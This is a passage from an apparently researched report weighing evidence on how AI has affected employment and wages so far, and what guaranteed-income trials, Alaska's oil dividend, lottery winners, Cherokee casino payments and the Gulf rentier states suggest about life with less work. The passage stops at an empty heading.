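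Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation over time, so anything that affects both groups equally, such as high interest rates hurting all software developers, cancels out. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but they had earned that much more before chatbots existed. After allowing for this, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or said they saved over an hour a day, earned no more as a result.

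Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which is hard to reconcile with AI having caused the fall.

A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it has lost customers to a rival that uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. Some American research finds that adopting firms slowed junior hiring, but it identifies those firms from their job adverts, which may be a poor guide to who uses the tools. The Danish records are good evidence that AI didn't cause most of the early decline in Denmark, but they stop in December 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so they are weak evidence about what has happened since.

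The work did change. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and up to 17 per cent took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to change occupation. The pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other workers, but they were too few to raise average pay.

### The national mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures what share of the whole American workforce would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. If a town goes from 60 clerks and 40 carers to 55 clerks and 45 carers, the share is 5 per cent. The researchers compare the change since ChatGPT's release with the change over the same number of months after earlier technologies, such as the internet, arrived.

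A 2025 article for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, described the labour market as broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs had changed by only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread. Recent graduates were having slightly more trouble than older ones, but Fortune (2025) reported that the difference was too small to suggest technology was the main reason. An updated analysis in October 2026 again found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

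This method doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes, but it puts a rough limit on how large that effect can have been. The Stanford result is within that limit. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57 per cent of them had exposed jobs in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among young people in exposed jobs is therefore only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which would be easy to miss in the national mix of jobs.

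The overall figures are mixed. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment can fall despite job losses when fewer people look for work. About 62 per cent of adults are in the labour force, so just under 60 per cent have a job. In Denmark, the 11 exposed occupations accounted for a fifth of the country's hours and earnings both before and after chatbots arrived.

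Labour's share of American income is low, but AI has probably had little to do with it so far. In the third quarter of 2025 workers received 53.8 per cent of the output of non-farm businesses, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. This measure leaves out government, among other things, so it is lower than the share for the whole economy, which is about 60 per cent. The non-farm business share was about 63 per cent in 2000 and 57 per cent in 2016, so most of the fall came before AI entered office work.

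### Larger effects on graduates and pay

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds bigger effects. It compares new graduates by how exposed their college subject is to AI. Graduates in the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 per cent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

That seems to contradict Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found no obvious relationship between young people's starting pay and exposure to AI. Both findings can be true because the studies count different people. A graduate who gets a programming job earns about the usual salary for a programmer her age, and a graduate who doesn't may take a job in a shop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only the programmer's salary when they measure pay in programming, while the other study counts both people. The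 payroll figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which firms could cut without touching salaries.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment company Apollo, finds the reverse of the Stanford pattern. It compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and estimates that real wage growth since 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated loss is 24.3 per cent for service workers and not significant for top earners.

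A loss of a quarter in about two years would be enormous, and it is odd that AI would hit the lowest-paid hardest when they probably use it least. Employers were very short of cooks and cleaners after the pandemic and raised their pay quickly, so low-paid office jobs would look weak by comparison even without AI. The paper's result therefore deserves less weight than the payroll and register studies, which follow individual workers.

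### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for more than 87,000 cuts between January and May 2026 (Moadel, *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total*, 2026). By the end of November, they had blamed it for 142,393 cuts that year, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160 per cent more than a year earlier (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

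Employers in the United States lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The cuts blamed on AI in eleven months were less than 1 per cent of all layoffs and dismissals in that time. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent over the same period, to 692,510.

The monthly figures also fluctuate more than AI's abilities do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies seem to account for much of the total. In November Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, so that one plan may account for most of November's AI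 cuts. The plan covers making and moving goods, so the cuts blamed on AI probably include a good deal of ordinary factory automation, and the jobs will go over several years.

Employers' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of the cause. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, has a reason to blame AI, because investors prefer that explanation. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts announced job cuts, has said that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work.

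The count can also be too low because it leaves out jobs that firms decide not to fill, and payroll records suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way. Goldman Sachs tried to include such losses and estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month. That is some 130,000 a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

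### When AI speeds up only part of a job

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI models' scores on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. Total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has still grown since ChatGPT's release, possibly because the work AI does best is only part of most jobs. Programmers, for example, do much more than write code.

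Suppose a new version of a program takes 100 hours of work, 40 on writing code and 60 on deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and talking to customers. If AI halves the coding time to 20 hours, each version takes 80 hours and the same team can produce 25 per cent more versions. Even if coding took no time, each version would still take 60 hours and the team could produce only two thirds more, because the remaining human tasks limit output, as they do in the models of automation.

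That protects programmers only while AI is bad at the other 60 hours of work, and AI models already test and review code. Jobs also depend on demand. If a team can produce 25 per cent more software and customers want that much more, it keeps all its staff. If demand stays the same, the firm needs 80 people where it used to need 100, and the easiest way to cut staff is to stop hiring beginners.

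## Experiments that gave people a guaranteed income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. Supporters now often present it as an answer to AI. Mureithi (2026) argues in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that if a few companies can produce more with fewer workers, everyone else will need another way to share in the wealth. Governments and charities have tested smaller versions, usually called guaranteed income, by paying randomly chosen people and comparing them with similar people who received little or nothing. Most of these trials tested whether people work less when they receive the payments. Some also measured spending, health and happiness, which would matter more in an economy that needed few workers.

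### Payments that shrink as people earn

The United States ran four trials between 1968 and 1980, and Canada ran one in Manitoba. They tested a negative income tax, which pays a family less as it earns more:

payment = guarantee − reduction rate × earnings

With a guarantee of $1,000 a month and a reduction rate of 50 per cent, a family with no earnings gets $1,000, a family earning $1,200 gets $400, and a family earning $2,000 gets nothing.

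The American trials enrolled 8,750 families, mostly on low incomes, and gave more than 4,900 of them a guaranteed income, according to GAO's *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors. Most payments lasted about three years. When the guarantee was near the poverty line and payments fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, husbands worked 2 hours a week (6 per cent) less than they otherwise would have, wives 2.5 hours (20 per cent) and single mothers 2.8 hours (15 per cent).

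Few people stopped working altogether. Widerquist (2024) explains in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s* that most of the reduction in work came from people taking longer to find their next job. He also lists benefits that got less attention at the time. In some of the trials, children did better at school and stayed there longer, families ate better, and fewer babies had a low birth weight.

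Most of the researchers thought the results were promising, because they had expected people to work somewhat less and the drop was small enough to be affordable. Many members of Congress and journalists treated any drop as a reason to reject the idea. One newspaper headline read "Guaranteed Income Against Work Ethic". The critics were right to worry about cost, though. If the family earning $1,200 works a tenth less, its earnings fall to $1,080 and its payment rises from $400 to $460, so the programme costs 15 per cent more.

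The other dispute was over whether the payments broke up marriages. In early results from the largest trial, in Seattle and Denver, researchers attributed a 44 per cent rise in family break-ups to the payments. These results became public in 1978, while Congress was debating President Carter's welfare reform. The other American trials showed no comparable rise, and couples in the Manitoba trial were less likely to divorce if they received payments. Widerquist adds that if some wives left because they no longer depended on their husbands' money, it is hard to call that a harm.

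The data are also flawed because many families dropped out and some misreported their income. A family that lost 50 cents of its payment for each dollar it reported had a reason to hide earnings, so work probably fell less than measured.

### Letting unemployed people keep the money

In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government gave 2,000 randomly chosen people €560 a month, tax-free, in place of their minimum unemployment benefit, and compared them with people who stayed on the benefit. The payment was about the same size as the benefit, but recipients no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the full amount if they found one.

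The basic income made work pay much better. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that someone who took a job at €2,000 a month would on average have kept about €690 of it under the old rules, after taxes and lost benefits, and about €1,150 with the basic income. But in the first year, recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49 days, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

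In the second year, people who received the guaranteed income worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group. But the government had also tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group more, so nobody can separate the effect of the income from the effect of the stricter conditions.

Many recipients had been unemployed for a long time, a third had only a basic education, and a quarter had an immigrant background. Their main obstacle was probably finding an employer who would hire them, rather than a lack of incentive. Most kept using the employment services even though they no longer had to, partly because they got extra money for taking part in training and similar schemes.

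Recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and felt less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). This evidence is weaker because fewer than a third of recipients, and an even smaller share of the comparison group, answered the survey.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The largest recent American trial paid 1,000 people an unconditional $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded OpenResearch, the non-profit laboratory that ran the study. He believes that AI may make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

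Participants were between 21 and 40 years old. Their households had an average income of about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the additional $950 a month was worth 38 per cent of it. About 96 per cent of participants answered the final main survey, which is unusually high for a study this long. Pathways to Work, a government clearinghouse, rates the design "High".

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group (roughly 5 per cent), and their partners cut back by about as much. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. At 40 hours a week per job, that alone would lower average hours by about 1.6, so nearly everyone who worked kept their usual hours, and a few more people were between jobs. Recipients' spells without work lasted 8.6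 months on average, compared with 7.8 months for the comparison group.

Surveys alone show a fall in employment of 2.2 points, while employers' reports to the state show 6.6. The figure of 3.9 combines the two. Employers' reports leave out most gig work and self-employment, but recipients didn't report doing more of either.

For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents, so the additional $950 a month left it about $675 better off. Recipients spent more on almost everything, especially everyday goods and services, and saved almost nothing. They were also more likely to move house.

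Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that people used the security of a guaranteed income to find better jobs, study, start businesses or look after their children, as supporters had hoped. Wages and working conditions did not improve, and the data rule out even a small gain. Recipients took more interest in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. They spent most of their additional free time on leisure and none of it on childcare. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, but older recipients, if anything, studied less.

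Recipients were happier and less stressed in the first year, but these gains had mostly disappeared by the second. Physical health, including blood test results, did not improve, and the effects on children were limited.

Before seeing the results, 43 economists forecast the effects on work. On average, they were nearly right about hours and employment. They wrongly expected higher wages and more people in college.

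Recipients in the trial spent more, had more free time and rated their lives about as highly as the comparison group did. Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, was therefore wrong to write that the payments "worsened the quality of life for recipients". Recipients did report more disabilities and health problems, perhaps because they saw doctors more often. Critics have a stronger case when they argue that $36,000 per person bought no lasting improvement in health, skills or jobs.

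Supporters emphasise choice. Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director, told The 19th (2024), "Asking if cash is good is kind of like saying, 'Is food good?'" Vivalt and colleagues note that people who choose free time over additional pay show how much they value it. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether an hour of leisure for a poor person is a benefit or a drawback.

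### Full-time workers in Germany

German researchers found that people given a guaranteed income did not withdraw from work. In their study, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. The almost 1,700 participants, including the comparison group, were aged 21 to 40 and had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, according to the Frankfurt School, one of the institutions that worked on the study.

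*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports no change in employment or in how often people switched jobs. Slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education. There may have been a shift to part-time work, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. If real, it would reduce tax revenue by about €90 per recipient a month, or 7.5 per cent of the payments.

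With only 122 recipients, the trial could have missed a modest effect. If weekly hours typically differ by about ten between workers, a simple comparison has a margin of error of almost two hours, which is larger than the fall in hours that Vivalt and colleagues measured in the United States.

*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients' mental health and satisfaction with life improved significantly, and that they gave almost 8 per cent of the money to charity, family or friends. It is not clear why the Germans became happier when the American gains faded. The Germans had steadier incomes to begin with, so the money may have been extra for them, while many Americans needed it for bills.

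### The effects on work compared

The table shows the change in weekly hours, scaled to a payment worth 40 per cent of household income so that the effects can be compared. The scaling assumes that doubling a payment doubles its effect, which is only a rough guide. The range for the negative income tax covers families earning from the poverty line, where the payment added 50 per cent to earnings, to one and a half times the poverty line, where it added 17 per cent.

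| Trial and group | Payment as a share of income | Measured change in weekly hours | Change for a 40% payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax, husbands | 17–50% | −2.0 | −1.6 to −4.8 |
| Negative income tax, wives | 17–50% | −2.5 | −2.0 to −6.0 |
| Texas and Illinois, recipients | 38% | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Texas and Illinois, recipients and partners together | 38% | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| Germany, single workers | 46–109% | none detected | none detected |
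| Finland, unemployed people | 0% if out of work | about +0.2 | can't be scaled |

The negative income tax probably reduced work more than the payments in Texas and Illinois did because it gave families money and also let them keep only about half of each additional dollar they earned. Recipients in Texas and Illinois kept the whole payment however much they earned, so the fall in hours there reflects only the additional money. Many wives in the 1970s also moved in and out of paid work more readily than women do now.

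Finland's experiment raised the reward for working and left people's income when out of work the same, so economists would expect people to work more, and if anything they did.

The German and American results are harder to reconcile. Only 58 per cent of the Americans had a job when the trial began, and many of those jobs were low-paid ones that people often leave. The Germans were already working, and giving up a secure job for a three-year payment would have been risky. The American effect was also larger in Texas than in Illinois. Employment grew faster in Texas, so people there may have felt more confident of finding another job.

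Smaller American trials mostly found no effect on employment, which is compatible with the results from Texas and Illinois. One of them, Baby's First Years, paid 400 mothers $333 a month for six years. If the effect seen in Texas and Illinois were proportional to the payment, these mothers would have worked about half an hour a week less, which a trial of that size could not detect.

### Shops, wages and prices in Kenyan villages

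Most trials pay a few people scattered across a large city, so they can't show what happens to prices or wages when everybody has more money. The charity GiveDirectly paid whole villages in Kenya instead. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, the trial covered 295 villages with 14,474 households and assigned each village to one of four groups. In 44 villages, every adult was to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years. In another 80, every adult was to receive the same amount for two years. In 71 villages, every adult received a single payment of about $500, equal in value to the two-year payments. The remaining 100 villages received nothing.

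Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed the villages after almost two years, when adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount. In the villages with 12-year payments, the payments equalled about 15 per cent of what similar villages spent. Businesses' revenue minus costs, not counting the family's own labour, rose by about half. There were 25 per cent more businesses outside farming. Nearly all of the growth was in shops, which seem to have stocked a wider range of goods.

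People in these villages worked as many total hours as before, but they did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses. Workers from elsewhere seem to have taken the farm jobs, and wages rose. Households ate more protein, and reports of depression fell substantially.

Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in prices at nearby markets, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise or fall. The value recipients put on their land rose by more than the money they had received, although they owned no more land than before. Some of that increase reflects new buildings and other improvements, and some probably reflects a belief that the same plot would now sell for more.

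Shopkeepers can order more soap when customers have more money, but the village has a limited amount of land. If robots made goods cheap, a national payment would probably raise the price of soap very little, but it could raise rents, and landlords would then receive part of the payment.

The single payments did at least as much for business as the 12-year payments, which would total six times as much money. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who did not work on the trial, called this finding impressive in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). Someone who needed $250 to stock a shop would have to save every regular payment for 11 months, but could open the shop at once with a single payment of $500. The two-year payments did the least for business, perhaps because people could not afford to invest the early payments as they could with 12 years of payments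 ahead. The monthly payments did more for mental health than the single ones, perhaps because they kept coming if a business failed.

Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. A reader commenting on the charity's summary, *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, asked what had happened in neighbouring villages. If the new shops took customers from shops a few miles away, the total gain was smaller than it looks, but neighbours who took over the farm jobs benefited.

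The businesses also depended on conditions that a highly automated economy might not have. The villages had few shops, residents could hardly borrow, and a person with a little stock and some spare time could earn a living. If robots could run a shop more cheaply, a similar payment might raise spending without creating new work for people.

### American pilots reported in 2026

American cities, states and charities have run more than 250 guaranteed-income pilots in the past decade, according to *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the Economic Security Project, which supports such programmes. The pilots vary greatly in quality. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed them for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, using a Stanford database that includes any programme with "regular, unconditional cash payments". Some of these programmes have a randomly chosen comparison group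 and others don't. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people found jobs because of the money or because the economy recovered from the pandemic.

Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), a reporter who followed some of the recipients said they could afford "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data". Surveys may miss such benefits, but the pilots lasted only a year, and in Texas and Illinois the gains in well-being faded after the first year.

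The UBI piloters network (2026) describes a randomised study that followed people for 18 months after the payments ended, but says it is still largely an open question whether gains last. No large randomised trial appears to have reported results for people who lost their jobs to AI.

### What no trial has tested

A national UBI in a world with more robots than people would be permanent, unlike the trials. Someone with a three-year payment who leaves a good job must find another one when the money stops, so trials probably understate how much people would cut back on work. In the Texas and Illinois trial, the reduction in hours grew at first, then seemed to shrink near the end as recipients prepared for life without the money. Recipients in Seattle and Denver took about 2.4 years to adjust fully.

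The negative income tax trials also have a bias in the other direction. For three years, people lost less income than usual by taking time off, so some may have taken a break they would otherwise have taken later. On balance, a permanent payment would probably reduce work more. Studies of lottery winners and of Alaskans, who receive a yearly payment from the state's oil wealth, provide better evidence on this.

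The payments in the trials were also small. Most added to a wage rather than replacing it, and none came close to Musk's "universal high income". People who received much larger payments would almost certainly work less.

A UBI would go to everyone, which could change the results in either direction. The negative income tax trials recruited people near the poverty line, for whom the payment was large compared with their wages, so the trials probably overstate the percentage fall in work across the whole population. One computer simulation cited by Widerquist estimated the national reduction at about a third of what the trial in Gary, Indiana, found. Within the Texas and Illinois sample, however, people with higher incomes reduced their work more.

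If a guaranteed income led many people to work less, employers would have to raise wages to attract workers, which would bring some people back. Trials leave this out and so overstate the fall in work. But they also leave out changes in custom, which could lead them to understate it. A person whose friends all take Fridays off has more reason to do the same, and in a trial most of her friends don't receive the income.

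No trial has made recipients pay for the money through their own taxes. Donors paid for the Kenyan, German and OpenResearch payments. Suppose every adult earns $4,000 a month and the government gives each one $1,000, paid for by a 25 per cent tax on earnings. Everyone's income stays at $4,000, but people keep only 75 cents of each additional dollar they earn. Trials without such a tax therefore overstate how much better off the average person would be and understate how much less people would work. The negative income tax trials came closer to including such a tax, because they reduced the payment as people earned more. If the government taxed income from robots instead, the tax wouldn't directly reduce people's take-home pay.

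Finally, every trial took place in an economy where most people who wanted work could eventually find it. If there were far fewer jobs than applicants and one person stopped looking, someone else would usually fill the job they might have taken, so total employment would hardly fall. The trials therefore probably overstate how much a guaranteed income would reduce output in such an economy.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how people would feel if most of them had no job. Most recipients had a wage as well as the payment, or could expect to have one again. The money would help someone with no other income far more than it helped recipients in Texas and Illinois, but she might still be worse off than when she had a job. The Finnish recipients are the nearest comparison because they were all unemployed at the start. They were more satisfied than similar people on ordinary benefits, but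 most of the people around them had jobs, and nobody has run a trial in a place where most people don't.

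## Populations that already live partly on unearned income

In October 2026 the state of Alaska began paying $1,200 each to nearly 600,000 residents, whether or not they worked. It has made a similar payment every year since 1982, so Alaskans can plan on the money in a way that people in a three-year trial can't. Lottery winners, members of a Cherokee tribe that owns a casino and citizens of the oil-rich Gulf states also live partly on income they didn't work for.

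### Alaska's dividend

When Alaska first received large sums from the North Slope oilfields in the 1970s, its legislators quickly spent nearly $900 million. Voters then set up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the oil royalties in shares and other assets. Nearly anyone who has lived in the state for a year, including children, can claim a dividend from the fund. New oil money now adds very little to the fund (0.6 per cent of its value in 2016), so the dividend depends mostly on investment returns and politics.

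*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states, such as Utah and Wyoming, because there were no Alaskans without the dividend to compare with. The average matched Alaska before the dividend began in 1982, and the paper follows both until 2014. The share of people with a job was almost identical, 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, and most of that difference seems to have come from married women.

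Jones and Marinescu think two effects offset each other. Lottery studies suggest that the extra income alone should have lowered the share of people with a job by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spent the money locally, which should have raised that share by about 1 point. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which supports this explanation. As with the Kenyan payments, the boost from local spending would be weaker if robots ran the shops.

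The finding of no effect is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a 3-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise, so the dividend could have reduced employment by the full 1.7 points without the study detecting it.

Alaskans argue about the dividend's size every year. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026, or more than $120,000 per resident, and it supplied about two thirds of the money that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so the state pays for schools and police from the same money as the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the next year the state supreme court ruled that legislators don't have to follow the dividend formula in state law.

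Alaska set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, writes in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid about $3,900. He quotes an Alaskan economist who called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". The difference for a family of four is $10,800, which is 27 per cent of an income of $40,000 but only about 5 per cent of an income of $200,000. Paying the full amount would have cost the state another $1.8 billion, funded by new taxes, spending cuts or larger withdrawals from the fund.

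### Lottery winners

Lotteries choose winners by chance, as the guaranteed-income trials chose recipients, but the prizes can be far larger. In one Swedish lottery, winners go on a television show and draw a second ticket for a prize ranging from about $7,000 to $700,000. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied winners of this and two other Swedish lotteries. They found that yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. Someone who won $140,000 earned about $1,500 a year less, mostly by working shorter hours.

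American lottery winners responded more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (2023), Golosov, Graber and colleagues used tax records to follow 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000, and compared them with people who won later. For every $100 won, household earnings fell by about $2.30 a year. A 44-year-old who won $100,000 could draw roughly $4,100 a year from it until age 80, so a $2,300 drop in earnings would offset a little over half of the new income. Across all winners, Golosov and colleagues estimated that earnings fell by about 50 cents per dollar of unearned income.

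Older studies reported 11 to 14 cents. Golosov and colleagues attribute much of the gap to measurement, because some of those studies counted prizes before tax or left out spouses' earnings. Measured the same way, the Swedish response is still about 40 per cent smaller than the American one.

Among the poorest quarter of American lottery winners, earnings fell by $1.30 per $100 won, or roughly 30 cents per dollar of yearly income from the prize. OpenResearch's trial found almost the same drop among low-income people in Texas and Illinois, although its payments lasted only three years. The richest quarter of winners cut their earnings by $3.10 per $100, so a payment to everyone would probably reduce output by more than trials on poor households suggest.

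The average winner earned about $34,500 before the prize. If earnings kept falling by 50 cents per dollar, a payment of about $69,000 a year would bring them to zero. That is far outside the data, since half of the prizes were worth less than about $1,900 a year.

### Casino payments to the Eastern Band of Cherokee

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina. The tribe shares about half the profits equally among its members, and each adult received about $6,000 a year on average. Researchers had been following 1,420 local children, a quarter of them Cherokee, since 1993, so they knew how the families were doing before the money arrived.

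*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) compares the youngest children, who lived at home for six years of payments, with the oldest, who did so for two. It uses children from families without payments to control for other changes in the area. For the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to one more year of schooling by the age of 21. It also made teenagers 22 per cent less likely to have committed a minor crime. Parents didn't work less, and they got on better with their children.

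The children had another reason to finish school. The tribe paid their own shares into a trust, and they could collect the money at 18 if they had graduated or at 21 if they had not. The youngest had presumably built up the largest sums.

The benefits lasted into adulthood. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, found that at 25 and 30 the Cherokee participants had about a third as many anxiety symptoms and half as many depression symptoms as their neighbours, after allowing for differences in childhood. The gap was larger for those whose families had received more money. But the tribe also spent casino profits on services such as health care and housing, and the study can't fully separate their effects from those of the cash.

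### The Gulf states

Six oil and gas exporters on the Persian Gulf come closest to an economy in which others do most of the work. The table combines official 2024 figures from GLMM's *GCC*, a dataset on Gulf populations, with 2022 estimates from De Bel-Air's *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (2025) for the two countries that don't publish the split between nationals and foreigners.

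| Country | Citizens' share of population | Foreigners per citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 57% | 0.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 56% | 0.8 |
| Bahrain | 47% | 1.1 |
| Kuwait | 32% | 2.1 |
| United Arab Emirates (2022) | 13% | 6.7 |
| Qatar (2022) | 12% | 7.3 |

Citizens make up an even smaller share of workers. Figures in Emirates 24/7's *GCC youth population exceeds 23.5 million, representing 38.2% of total population* imply that about 5.7 million (15 per cent) of the region's 37 million workers in 2025 were citizens. So there is more than one foreign worker for each citizen, children included. If a robot that could do one person's work replaced each foreign worker, robots would outnumber citizens.

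Oil and gas supply much of the Gulf states' income but employed less than 3 per cent of their workers, according to Ahmed's *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC* (IMF, 2012). Governments share the money with citizens through subsidies, free services and, above all, well-paid public jobs. In Kuwait, about 397,000 citizens had public jobs in June 2026, according to GPA's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists*. That is at least four in five working Kuwaitis.

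Oil wealth has not stopped most Saudi men from working. According to GASTAT's *Labor force participation rate of Saudi females reaches 36.2%*, 64.3 per cent of Saudi men had a job or were looking for one in late 2025, only a few points below the rate for American men. Law and custom kept more Saudi women out of work than oil money did. Their participation rate has roughly doubled since 2017, as the government lifted the ban on women driving and loosened other restrictions.

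But public jobs and high pay have kept citizens out of most private firms. Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* reports that Saudi men earned two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same type of occupation in 2012. Employers therefore preferred foreigners, as a firm would prefer a robot that costs less than a person. The article calls many government jobs largely unproductive. When oil revenue fell, governments could afford fewer of them. After 2008, unemployment among citizens rose and some fell into poverty. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours have since set quotas for hiring citizens, and more citizens now work in private firms.

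The comparison with robots is limited because the foreign workers are people. Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depends on a citizen or company, which has often controlled whether the worker could change jobs or leave the country. Recent reforms have mostly helped highly skilled workers. Foreign workers also send money to their families and can object to how employers treat them. Governments have deported them in large numbers.

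The Gulf states also had to decide who counts as an owner. They restrict citizenship partly to protect the value of its benefits. Alaska's first dividend plan was milder and set larger payments for long-standing residents, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. A country that paid large sums from robot income would have a similar reason to keep newcomers out.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

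Gulf rulers have secured citizens' loyalty partly by paying them. Political scientists call the Gulf states rentier states because their governments live on income from resources instead of taxes on work. A government that depends on taxes needs productive workers, so it has reason to provide schools and hospitals, and taxpayers can demand a say in return. Enough oil income lets a government do without those taxes and buy support, or pay an army to suppress opposition.

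Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. If AI does most of the work, they argue, governments and companies will earn their money from AI and lose their main reason to invest in people. Ordinary people would also lose the power to strike. An oil state still needs clerks, engineers and soldiers, while a government with capable enough robots might not. A government that taxed a handful of robot companies would depend on them, and so might answer to them instead of to voters.

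Researchers disagree about whether oil income makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and began receiving most of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal for democracy who collects the income from robots.

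Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's oil income into a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian. Governments have mostly kept to a rule of spending only about 3 per cent of the fund a year, and they spend it on public services instead of paying dividends to citizens. More than three quarters of Norwegians between 15 and 64 have jobs.

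Norway's experience gives existing democracies some reason for hope, since they too would have elections and courts before the robot income arrived. But the fund pays for only about a quarter of the Norwegian government's spending, and taxes on people and businesses pay for most of the rest. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show how a democracy would fare if it no longer needed its workers' taxes. Alaska, which is closer to that position, has remained a democracy, though its voters have been unable to protect a popular payment from repeated cuts.

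### Unemployment, retirement and purpose

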